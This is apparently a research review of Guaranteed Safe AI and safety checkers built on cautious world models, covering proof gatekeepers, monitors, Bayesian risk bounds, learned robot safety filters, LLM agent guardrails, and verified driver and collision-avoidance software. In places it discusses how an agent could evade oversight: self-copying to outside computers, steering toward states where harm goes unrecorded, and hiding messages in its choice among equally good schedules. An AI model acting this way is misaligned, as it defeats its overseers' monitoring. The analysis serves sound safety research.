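Greenblatt doubted that caution gains much, and used an example from Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher. It is the zero-day objection from the opening section: a model that can't tell code with hidden security flaws from safe code has to block all code. In the switch example, every program would be an untracked switch. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains such a flaw, and the specification allows a risk of one in 10,000. A model that can't tell the programs apart assigns each a risk of one in 1,000, which is above the limit, so the checker blocks all 1,000 programs to stop the one with the flaw.

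Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, gave a partial answer in the discussion below *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wrote that the AI system must supply both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" then checks the proof, which he said is simple and takes little computation. Finding a proof can take great intelligence, but a program that checks one is a few hundred lines long, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The gatekeeper then doesn't need the intelligence to spot flaws, because the agent has to write code that it can prove is safe.

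This works only for flaws that somebody has defined. In the paper's example of translating programs between languages, the specification rules out "specified classes" of vulnerabilities, and the world model includes assumptions about what an attacker can do. The paper also mentions that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. So Greenblatt's objection fails for specified flaws, provided that the agent can find a proof, but still holds for flaws nobody has specified. An agent that wants to email a contractor also can't prove what the contractor will do, because there is no program text to base a proof on.

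A similar dispute about DNA shows how crude a sound model can be. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans, which he thought would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro, who had co-written the proposal, replied that they had meant only that a biosafety board could list the allowed sequences and the machine would provably refuse all others. Such a machine needs no knowledge of biology, because it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. Its guarantee is close to vacuous for an AI system whose job is to design new sequences, since the machine would refuse them, though not for a laboratory that orders standard ones.

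### Accurate without being exact

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the general complaint that models are never good enough by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the actual temperature is 31, the prediction is accurate but far from exact. That prediction would be enough to approve a plan if the safety limit were 60 degrees, but if the limit were 40, the checker would have to reject the plan even though it was safe.

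Ammann's most ambitious example is a check on whether a virus can infect humans. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would take impossibly detailed data. To rule out infection, Ammann argues, it is enough to pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus has ten proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, the check needs 30,000 small calculations instead of one simulation of a body. It would also block some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

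That example has the right logical form, but Ammann says the wider system of defences built on it is beyond current capabilities. Each of the 30,000 answers would have to err on the side of caution. The predicate also covers only human infection, so a virus that destroyed crops could pass.

One commenter in the discussion called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and useful. This was apparently Hatfield-Dodds, since another participant later agreed with "Zac". He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Someone replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects should serve as tests.

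Ammann recommends the method more narrowly than the dispute suggests, for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann considers it less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, and not promising for chatbots. On this account, the two sides agree about much of what an open-ended agent might do.

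Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A possible answer is to limit what the agent can communicate. Ammann suggests proving that a solution is both correct and the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker rule would cap the information that its choice between acceptable solutions can carry. If the plant's agent could choose among 16 equally good schedules each day, it could send four bits a day, or 1,460 a year, enough for a hidden message of about 180 characters. One participant suggested treating people as safe from manipulation below some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows the right number. The participant added that the time an AI system takes to answer could also carry information.

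### Harm by arbitrary programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no checker could work, however good its model. They start from Alan Turing's result on the *halting problem*, which is that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program could run another program, T, in isolation and then harm people if and only if T stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

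The proof concerns a checker that is right about both harmful and harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A checker that refuses whatever it can't prove safe doesn't meet the second half of that definition, and doesn't need to. It could refuse every program that contains the instruction to harm people. It would then wrongly refuse the ones in which T never stops, but the operators would have little use for those programs.

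The theorem implies that such a checker must refuse some harmless programs. If it always gave an answer, never approved a harmful program and approved every harmless one, it would solve the problem that the theorem proves unsolvable. Similarly, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) states that any algorithm for deciding whether programs halt errs or gives no definite answer in infinitely many cases, but may still answer correctly in others. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, notes that the theorem's proof works "only for arbitrary programs". An agent restricted to programs that finish within a fixed time avoids the difficulty in principle, because a checker with a suitable model could run each one to the end.

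Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that programs could be restricted to make them verifiable. They accept that formal verification works for narrow classes of programs, such as train-scheduling software, but they think a superintelligence has to be free of those limits to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their objection depends on how much useful work a cautious checker would block, which can't be determined from the halting problem.

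The theorem also does not support the demand for a globally correct model. The difficulty is in computing what a program will do, and giving the checker a perfect description of the world would not remove it.

### Refusing to leave the model's domain

Every model is reliable only under certain conditions, and a checker can treat any departure from those conditions as a violation. For models derived from physics, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the specification require the system to stay within the domain where the theories are known to be accurate. For the tank, the rule might forbid using the equation if the last valve inspection was more than 30 days ago.

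The checker then has to predict whether a plan would break that rule, and it can't do this with the tank equation, which contains nothing about inspections. The engineers can either model what affects inspections or have the checker refuse any action whose effects the model doesn't represent. Refusing is much easier, but it works only if every action has to go through the checker. It also rules out email unless somebody adds email to the model.

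The paper's example of a self-driving car uses a softer rule. The car should meet a full specification in the scenarios its model covers and a smaller core specification elsewhere. Monitors check whether the assumptions still hold and start a backup action, if possible before the assumptions fail. This is sensible for a car, which can often slow down and stop. A suitable backup action is less obvious for a supply-chain agent, since stopping deliveries could itself do harm.

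### Whether a monitor acts in time

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being sound, and a monitor can detect signs that it isn't. The commenter who called useful over-approximations "risible" therefore went too far in thinking that monitoring, though an excellent idea, was pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, described in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, shows why both are useful. Its simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but its error has no certified limit, so only a monitor could reveal that it had stopped working.

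The post also describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, which combines a monitor with a proof. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler baseline controller as backup. The verifier only has to show, over a short horizon of at least two steps, that the baseline controller could still rescue the system, rather than that the advanced controller will always be safe.

Suppose the plant reads its gauge every five minutes and the baseline controller needs ten minutes to shut the inlet. Even with the outlet stuck, at most 10 cubic metres come in between readings and at most 20 while the inlet closes, so the tank is recoverable up to 980 cubic metres. The checker hands control to the baseline controller when the gauge shows more than 960, because two more five-minute steps could then take the level past 980. At worst, the gauge shows 970, the level is 980 at the handover five minutes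 later, and the tank fills to 1,000 without overflowing as the inlet closes.

This calculation leaves out the contractor's diary, the corrosion and the email because it already allows for the outlet failing for any reason. It still assumes that the gauge, the inlet and the baseline controller work. If an email could also postpone the inlet's maintenance, the calculation would have to account for the contractor.

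A monitor helps only if it detects a problem early enough for a response to prevent irreversible harm. When an outlet sticks, the harm becomes irreversible after 100 minutes, and the response takes about 15. If the predicate is "the AI has copied itself to an external computer", the violation may be complete within seconds, and shutting down the original afterwards doesn't undo it. A program with a hidden security flaw can match every prediction for years, until somebody exploits the flaw.

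The agent may also affect what the monitor records. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case in which the record of harm is reliable except in a few states that are difficult to reach. An agent could steer towards one of those states, so that harm happens but the record shows none. A monitor adds little for violations that are fast, hidden or open to tampering, so the check before the action has to be right.

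### How small errors add up

A sound model never misses a violation, but the engineers may not be certain that their model is sound. If the chance of error is ε per step, the paper's bound for n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which falls quickly as n grows. With an ε of 0.001, the bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. An agent that acts every hour takes 8,760 steps in a year, which lowers the bound to about 0.0002, too low to be useful. Keeping it at 0.99 for a year would require an ε of about one in 870,000.

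The bound is pessimistic because it treats every model error as though it caused a violation. For an over-approximation, ε can be the chance that the model doesn't allow something that happens, so false alarms don't count towards it. Engineers can therefore reduce ε by making the model more cautious.

Suppose the flow out of the tank follows a bell curve with an average of 70 cubic metres an hour and a standard deviation of 5. The engineers can choose the minimum outflow the model assumes.

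| Outflow assumed | Hours in which the real outflow is lower | Bound after 100 hours | Longest fill from 800 cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 | 2.3% | 10% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| At least 50 | 0.003% | 99.7% | 2 hours 51 minutes |

Shortening the longest fill by 29 minutes raises the bound from 10% to 99.7%. Such a small reduction is enough because large deviations are very rare on a bell curve. A valve that sticks doesn't follow that curve, and covering that case would cut the longest fill to an hour and 40 minutes.

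*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Repeating the same proof with the same model wouldn't reduce the total risk, because ten runs of 100 steps carry as much risk as one run of 1,000. The pause helps only if people use it to compare the model with the plant and correct any discrepancies.

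### Caution across many candidate models

Engineers may not know which of several models is sound. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee decides by vote, it may outvote the member who is right and approve a harmful action. If it instead adopts the highest estimate of harm any member gives, that estimate can't be lower than the true risk.

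In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method gives each a *posterior* probability, which is its probability given the data. For each action, it picks the "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. It then uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as the bound.

Suppose there are three theories about the plant's outlet. If the outlet works properly, a given schedule has a 0.1% chance of causing an overflow. If silt has half blocked the outlet, the chance is 4%, and if the outlet is about to stick, the chance is 60%.

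| Data so far | Posterior: works | Posterior: half blocked | Posterior: about to stick | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 70% | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| More | 95.95% | 4% | 0.05% | 4% |
| A lot | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In the first row, a weighted average of the three theories would put the risk at about 4%, so a checker using that average with a 5% limit would approve the schedule. Under the cautious rule, the checker refuses it. As the data rule out the theories that predict high risk, the bound falls and the checker can approve more.

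Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data the bound is at least as high as the true risk. Their result for the simplest case makes several assumptions:

- The true theory is among the candidates, which may be infinite in number but must be countable.
- It had a probability above zero before any data came in.
- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- No two candidates imply the same distribution of observations.

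Under these conditions, the true theory will, with probability one, eventually have the largest posterior. From then on, the cautious theory's posterior can't be larger than the true theory's. But the cautious theory's posterior multiplied by its harm estimate is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, so its harm estimate must be at least as high as the true risk.

The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and results about speed need further assumptions. In the second row, if the outlet is about to stick and the observations have been misleading, the bound is 4% but the true risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues also study data that are not independent and describe a general trade-off between how tight a bound is and the probability that it holds.

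The first assumption brings back part of the demand for a globally correct model. Nobody has to know which candidate is true, but in this version one of them must give the right probabilities for everything in the observations, including things unrelated to harm. If none does, the posterior can still concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth overall. A candidate could be closest overall because it predicts the taste of the water very well, and still be wrong about overflows, so the bound on harm doesn't automatically carry over.

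The last assumption is awkward for an open-ended agent. Suppose two theories agree about everything the plant has done so far, but only one implies that the agent's first email will lead to a stuck valve. No number of past schedules can show which theory is right, but a checker can still assume the worse one and refuse the email. Greenblatt worried that under this approach, a system that is conservative over a million models might never do anything. The theories that nobody can test on past data are the ones that will keep causing refusals. To approve the email, the operators would need a different kind of evidence, such as how the plant schedules its inspections.

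## Experiments with learned models used as safety checks

An engineer can write the tank equation from the plant's drawings, but nobody has such an equation for a robot arm handling a bag of sweets or for a software agent. In those cases, engineers train the checker's model on recorded data. They usually can't prove that the model errs on the side of caution, but they can measure how often it misses a violation and how often it blocks something harmless.

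### Learning only how the safety margin changes

The reply to the argument for a globally correct model holds that a model may be wrong about everything except violations. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, tried something very close to this on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that tips over unless its motor keeps correcting it. They used a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero or more while the machine is safe and negative once it isn't. For the tank, h could be the room left. The controller may take any action that meets the barrier condition, which in its simplest form is

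dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Suppose α is 0.5 per hour. With 200 cubic metres of room left, the room may shrink by up to 100 cubic metres an hour, so the usual rate of 50 is acceptable, but the rate of 120 with a stuck outlet is not. With 20 cubic metres left, the room may shrink by up to 10 an hour. The permitted rate falls to zero along with the room, so a tank that always meets the condition never overflows. If the agent proposes an action that breaks the condition, the controller takes the nearest action that meets it.

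The condition contains only one rate of change, dh/dt, so the model has much less to learn. Four numbers describe the Segway (its position, its speed, its tilt and how fast the tilt is changing), and it has one input, the motor voltage. Correcting a full model would take eight functions, two for each number, with one for the error when the motor is off and one for the error in the motor's effect. Taylor and colleagues corrected only dh/dt, so they learned two. In general, with n state variables and m inputs, the full model requires n(1 + m) functions and the barrier requires 1 + m.

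The reduction in what has to be learned for the Segway is smaller than it looks, because four of the eight error functions are zero and don't need to be learned anyway. They are zero because position changes at exactly the rate given by the speed, and tilt changes at exactly the rate given by the tilt rate. Both barrier functions also take all four variables (position, speed, tilt and tilt rate) as inputs. If speed affects how the Segway tips, the engineers still have to measure it, which is a small example of Greenblatt's point about intermediate variables.

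The two functions cover every voltage, even untried ones, because the equations assume that the motor's effect is proportional to the voltage. In simulation, the researchers changed the Segway's mass and electrical properties by up to 15% without giving the controller the new values. With the uncorrected model, h fell below zero twice. After ten training runs, the corrected controller kept h above zero. A real Segway improved in the same way after three training runs. The researchers demonstrated this only on particular runs and did not report a rate of misses or false alarms.

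The researchers also expected each new controller to take the Segway into states where the learned functions might be wrong, so they designed the method to collect more data with each controller in turn. In the simulation, they shifted gradually from the old controller to the new one, which mostly avoided unfamiliar situations rather than testing them.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, calculated how far a system could cross its safety limit because of the model's remaining error. If the predicted dh/dt is never off by more than δ, h can't fall below −δ/α. With α at 0.5 per hour and an error of at most 10 cubic metres an hour, the tank could exceed its limit by up to 20 cubic metres, so the engineers could set the limit at 980 instead of 1,000. Errors about the taste of the water don't affect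 this bound.

This strongly supports the reply, but the formula needs a value for δ. In the Segway tests, the researchers used the worst error along a run, calculated after the run had finished. A guarantee for future runs needs an error limit that also holds in states the Segway hasn't visited, and they left finding one to future work. The method also assumes that the real machine can still do what the barrier condition requires. For example, the tank's inlet must be able to shut, and maintenance described in an email could prevent that.

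### Purpose-built and general models with the same capacity

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared narrow models with general ones, which the Segway tests didn't do. Their tasks were navigating four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They recorded what happened under random actions and trained both kinds of model on the recordings. The general models fitted all the transitions as closely as they could. The narrow models fitted only the one-step predictions that a planner would use, for every available action. The researchers limited the capacity of both, for instance by requiring a large table of transition probabilities to be built from a small number of patterns.

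Grimm and colleagues then trained a policy in each model and ran it in the actual environment. Over 30 runs per setting, the purpose-built models generally led to better policies, most clearly when model capacity was smallest. A small general model uses some of its capacity on details the planner doesn't need. They also proved that the general method can pick the wrong model even when the limited set contains one that is exactly right for the purpose.

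The experiments measured how well the policies did their tasks, though, and a model built for a task can be worse for safety. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that a safe choice depends on. If the water plant trained a small model to predict its electricity bill, the model might treat a nearly full tank and a half-full one as the same. The experiments therefore favour specialised models only if the models specialise in the safety predicate itself.

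### Shields

*Shielding* divides the work in the same way when people can list the states. The model contains the safety-relevant part of the environment, and the checker calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a limit. In a warehouse, the model might contain the positions of robots and workers but not the contents of the parcels. If the model is right and the calculation is exact, the shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds the limit within the horizon it checks.

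Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that shielding and related methods either need an accurate explicit model of the safety-relevant aspects of the environment, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale. Delgrange thinks these assumptions fail in open-ended settings. For example, a delivery robot trained in a main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this, but experiments with robots have tested a similar idea.

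### Filters that learn from camera images

A spill is easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to describe in equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on camera images and a classifier that recognises failures. They then used reinforcement learning inside the model to estimate whether the robot could still avoid failure from each state. If a proposed action leads to a state where failure looks hard to avoid, their filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy.

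The filter needs only one number for each state, but the world model it relies on predicts a compressed version of the whole scene. These experiments therefore test whether a general learned model can answer a narrow question. The claim in the reply is stronger and concerns what a narrow model can do.

The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle while driving at constant speed. It could turn left, turn right or go straight. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 recordings of random driving, so the data covered all three actions. The car's equations are simple enough that a conventional method could calculate the right answers for comparison. The filter wrongly rated as safe about 1.4% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable, and wrongly rated as unsafe about 2.7% of the others. A second filter, trained with the car's exact position and equations, wrongly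 rated more of the unavoidable-crash states as safe (5%) but fewer of the others as unsafe (1%). When the researchers started the car in 250 states from which it could still escape, the image-based fallback policy prevented a crash in 240.

They then removed right turns from the training data. The filter became too cautious and rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This error was safe because the missing action was an escape route. We can infer little from it about a missing action that causes harm. If an email leads to the stuck valve, leaving emails out of the training data would not make the plant's checker any safer.

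The filter was less effective when the robot had to handle objects. In one simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The unfiltered policy knocked one over in 36% of 50 runs, and the filtered policy in 20%. With so few runs, the difference is only suggestive. A rival filter lowered the rate to 22% at its strictest setting, but left the task unfinished in 70% of those runs, which is close to the vacuous guarantee described earlier.

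The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 in which a person picked up the bag and spilled some. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled Skittles in about 73% of 15 runs without the filter and 26% of 15 runs with it, and three of the four spills with the filter involved a single Skittle. With only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. A good policy lifted the bag as reliably with the filter as without it, so false alarms did not visibly interfere.

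In the most informative tests, the researchers used unfamiliar bags and replayed a sequence of actions known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table, but failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery. The researchers suspect that the image-processing part of the model recognised the new bags as bags, but the part that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag bends. Changing one property of the object was enough to make the predictions unreliable, even though the actions were familiar.

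### Policies that find the model's errors

A learned model can wrongly predict a safe outcome when its training data didn't cover the situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with the simulated car. The training images never showed the car inside one of two danger zones. When the model predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped out of it and reappeared somewhere safe. Models of this kind often produce familiar scenes even when the input is unfamiliar, so a filter that checks only the predicted scene detects no danger.

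A policy trained inside such a model can learn to rely on the mistake. Seo and colleagues tested the earlier filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The filter's fallback policy proposed unfamiliar actions whose safety the model overestimated, even though the policy had been trained only to maximize predicted safety. This can happen because the policy searches for actions with high predicted safety, and some of the highest predictions are wrong.

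Wang and colleagues describe this as a general hazard of optimising with learned models. They add that a policy trained on imagined experience can keep the model's biases after it stops using the model. Nakamura and colleagues had tried to limit the problem by starting each imagined run from a real observation and stopping it after 25 steps, before the predictions drifted too far from the data.

Seo and colleagues instead designed their filter to treat unfamiliar outcomes as failures. They trained several predictors on the same data and measured how much the predictors disagreed about each action's result. The filter counted an outcome as unfamiliar if the disagreement exceeded a threshold, which they set using held-out recordings so that familiar actions would rarely be flagged.

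The car experiment used 1,000 safe recordings and a danger zone that appeared in none of them. The results depended heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold for disagreement | Unsafe states missed | Safe states blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower than calibrated | 4% | 15% |
| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher than calibrated | 57% | 2% |

The calibrated filter caught most cases of a danger it had no examples of. But the statistical guarantee behind the calibration limits only false alarms on familiar data, not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, and all the predictors can give the same wrong answer.

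On the block task, Seo and colleagues compared several filters from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Runs that ended in failure | Runs left unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| New filter, disagreement counts as failure | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Variant that doesn't separate disagreement from random noise | 18% | 28% | 51% |

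Halving the failures took about five times as many interventions as the earlier filter made. Some of those interventions must have been needed, so the 38% intervention rate is not a false-alarm rate, but the rise in unfinished runs suggests that others were unnecessary. Frequent intervention does not guarantee safety. A filter trained with a standard penalty for optimism, but without measuring uncertainty, overrode 55% of actions and still failed in 41% of runs, the same rate as with no filter.

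Even these figures come from a fairly gentle test, because the filters had to restrain the same policy that had generated the training data, and nobody had trained it to get past them. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The new filter prevented more collapses than the earlier one, but those sequences did not adapt to the filter either.

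### Predicting what a software agent's next action would cause

Designers can't list a software agent's possible actions as they can a car's, because the next one might be a click, a command or an email. Some recent guardrails use a large language model to predict the results of a proposed action, and pass any warning back to the agent. These guardrails come closer to covering any action than the robot experiments do, because words can describe almost anything an agent does on a computer.

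*SafePred* (2026) tested such a guardrail on agents that operate a computer, using tasks from the OS-Harm and WASP benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied with the safety policy, followed by the percentage in which the agent completed its task.

| Guardrail | Long-term risks, OS-Harm | Short-term risks, OS-Harm | Short-term risks, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 / 22.7 | 82.1 / 21.4 | 54.8 / 64.1 |
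| Generic defence | 100 / 2.3 | 91.1 / 26.8 | 77.4 / 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.2 / 6.8 | 92.9 / 37.5 | 92.9 / 76.2 |
| SafePred | 100 / 35.0 | 98.2 / 42.9 | 97.6 / 97.6 |

On the long-term tasks, the generic defence had perfect compliance but a success rate of only 2.3%. That is probably a single completed task, since most percentages in that column are multiples of one in 44. SafePred also had perfect compliance, and its success rate was higher than that of agents with no guardrail. A likely reason is that knowing the predicted consequence of an action helps the agent look for a safer way to do the task instead of giving up.

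These percentages mix the predictor's judgement with the agent's behaviour, so they don't measure the rates of misses and false alarms. On the long-term tasks, 93.2% of runs complied without any guardrail, so most runs may have had no violation to catch. On WASP, violations fell from 45.2% of runs to 2.4%. The remaining violations could be dangers that the predictor missed or warnings that the agent ignored. A false alarm could show up as a failed task, or not at all if the agent found another route. To measure the predictor's errors separately, researchers would have to record its prediction for each action and establish what the action would have done.

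*SafePred* also includes a smaller predictor, which the researchers trained on the predictions of a larger closed-source model. It reached about the same compliance as a guardrail using DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. That gives the reply some support, since a checker may need less general ability than the best available models have. But the smaller predictor learned from a larger model's predictions, so the result doesn't show that a narrow model could predict consequences without that help.

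*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions, agents that receive them as optional advice, and agents whose actions the predictions can restrict. Its title states the main conclusion. Optional advice is a limited safety check because the agent can read an accurate warning and act anyway.

Cost is another obstacle. According to *DreamGuard* (2026), existing guardrails of this type often rely either on a language model to reason ahead about each action, which is expensive, or on a set of actions specific to one domain. To save money, operators might check only the actions that look risky. They would then skip the email about the valve inspection, because it looks like routine office work.

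### From test environments to open-ended agents

A limited test can show that a model is inadequate. Two bags of M&M's were enough to refute any claim that the Skittles filter works for bags of sweets in general. Tests can also show which changes matter. The bag's stiffness affected the result but its colour did not, and the engineers can use this when they state the conditions under which they trust the filter.

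Successful tests are harder to generalise from. If a filter prevents every failure in 15 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs, it could still be 0.3%. Both limits assume that future actions come from the same mixture as the tested ones, which is not true when an agent searches for actions that pass the filter.

Researchers could make the tests more relevant by training an agent to get past the filter and reporting how the miss rate grows with the amount of search. Such a test would still cover only a limited amount of search, but it would measure a weakness that an average miss rate hides. None of the robot filters above was tested against such an agent.

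More searching within a test can't reveal actions that the test leaves out. The simulated car has three actions and can't acquire a fourth. The arm can't repaint its cameras, retrain the filter or ask a colleague to hold the bag, but an open-ended agent may be able to do the equivalent of each of these. If engineers add email to a simulated water plant, along with a contractor who reads the messages, the agent can postpone an inspection only if whoever wrote the simulation thought of inspections. The contractor will also react only in the ways that person included.

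The Segway result extends further than the others because part of its coverage comes from physics. The motor's effect is proportional to the voltage, so nobody had to test every voltage. A water plant could use the same approach if its hardware limited what the agent can do to the tank. The engineers would then need to establish the largest possible error in one rate of change, and could check that limit by experiment. If the agent can also change the hardware, for example by getting someone to replace a pump, the measured limit may no longer apply.

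## What verified systems in service show

The robot filters and software guardrails are still research projects, but engineers have relied on verified software for about twenty years. Some of it uses the kind of small, purpose-built model that the reply recommends. Its record shows what such models can catch and what happened when a detail they omitted turned out to matter.

### Device drivers and the rules of Windows

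Bugs in the drivers for printers and other devices caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006). Microsoft Research started the SLAM project in 2000 to check automatically whether a program uses an outside interface correctly (*SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, 2004). SLAM became the core of a tool called the Static Driver Verifier.

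The tool checks whether a driver obeys the rules for calling Windows, but not whether the driver does its job, for instance whether the printer prints. A driver takes a lock before using shared data and releases it afterwards. One rule forbids taking the lock twice in a row or releasing it when it is already free.

To check this rule, the tool can reduce the driver to its position in the code and one yes-or-no variable, locked or unlocked. Ball and colleagues estimate that the reduced model of a 100,000-line driver has about 200,000 states, few enough for a computer to search completely. If the reduced model produces a false alarm, the tool adds detail by counterexample-guided refinement.

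The tool also needs a model of Windows, because it analyses drivers without the Windows source code. The engineers deliberately designed this model to create difficult conditions for drivers. For example, one Windows routine can return only "success" or "insufficient resources" in the model, and the tool considers both results at every call. The model omits everything else the routine does.

In 2006, the team used the tool to check 126 drivers against more than 60 rules and found several errors in almost every driver. The team investigated some of the errors with developers, who accepted 75–80% of those as real. The team traced all the false alarms to mistakes in the rules or in the model of Windows.

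Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, tested an improved engine on 69 drivers of 1,000 to 30,000 lines. Each run checked one driver against one of 83 rules.

| Result | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Passed after a quick look at which functions call which | 2,477 |
| Passed after full analysis | 2,551 |
| Defect reported | 512, of which 2 were false |
| No useful result | 187 |

This was good enough for Microsoft to require a clean result from its own drivers before shipping them with Windows 7. Microsoft (2016) claims "less than 4% false alarms on real drivers", and the SLAM2 team says the rate had been 25.7%. But both figures appear to add the share of checks with no useful result to the share of reported defects that were false, even though these percentages have different bases. As a share of all checks, the two problems together fell from 6.7% to 3.3%. The test set also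 included programs with planted defects, so the 512 defects are not a count of bugs in Windows.

Missed violations matter more than false alarms in a safety check, and these engines have missed some. The older engine passed some drivers because it wrongly ruled out things they could do. The newer engine, SLAM2, passed two checks in which the older one had found a real defect, and the team was still investigating those two cases. A rival engine, Yogi, passed eight checks in which SLAM2 found a defect. A method that can't miss a violation in theory can still miss one if its implementation has a bug.

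Much of the progress came from better modelling of the drivers' surroundings. For a newer class of drivers, false reports fell from 25% of reported defects to zero between two releases of the tool. The drop was the same with the old and new engines, and Ball and colleagues attribute it mainly to better rules and a better model of Windows.

### Advice to pilots

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, it tells the pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identifies the positions from which each piece of advice is safe and proves the result.

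The predicate is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The model contains little more than the distance between the aircraft, their difference in height and their speeds. It leaves out the weather, the passengers and the destinations. The system can choose from fewer than twenty pieces of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more".

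The proof assumes that the pilot who gets the advice responds within a certain delay and with at least a certain acceleration, and that the other pilot keeps flying in a straight line at constant speed. A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot is told to climb. With the usual figures of a five-second delay and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, that pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute after 8.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after about 10.6. The advice is safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart at that moment.

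Suppose the two aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other after 11 seconds, and one pilot takes eight seconds to respond instead of five. That pilot's aircraft will have climbed only 36 feet by then. If the other pilot starts an identical climb at the same moment, the two aircraft will still be at the same height.

Pilots have not always behaved as such systems assume. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an older collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb and another to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died. A more accurate model of flight would not have helped, because the problem was that the system and the controller gave one crew conflicting instructions.

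Jeannin and colleagues also compared their theorem with the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with it. So a model with only a few variables was enough to reveal problems in a much more complex system.

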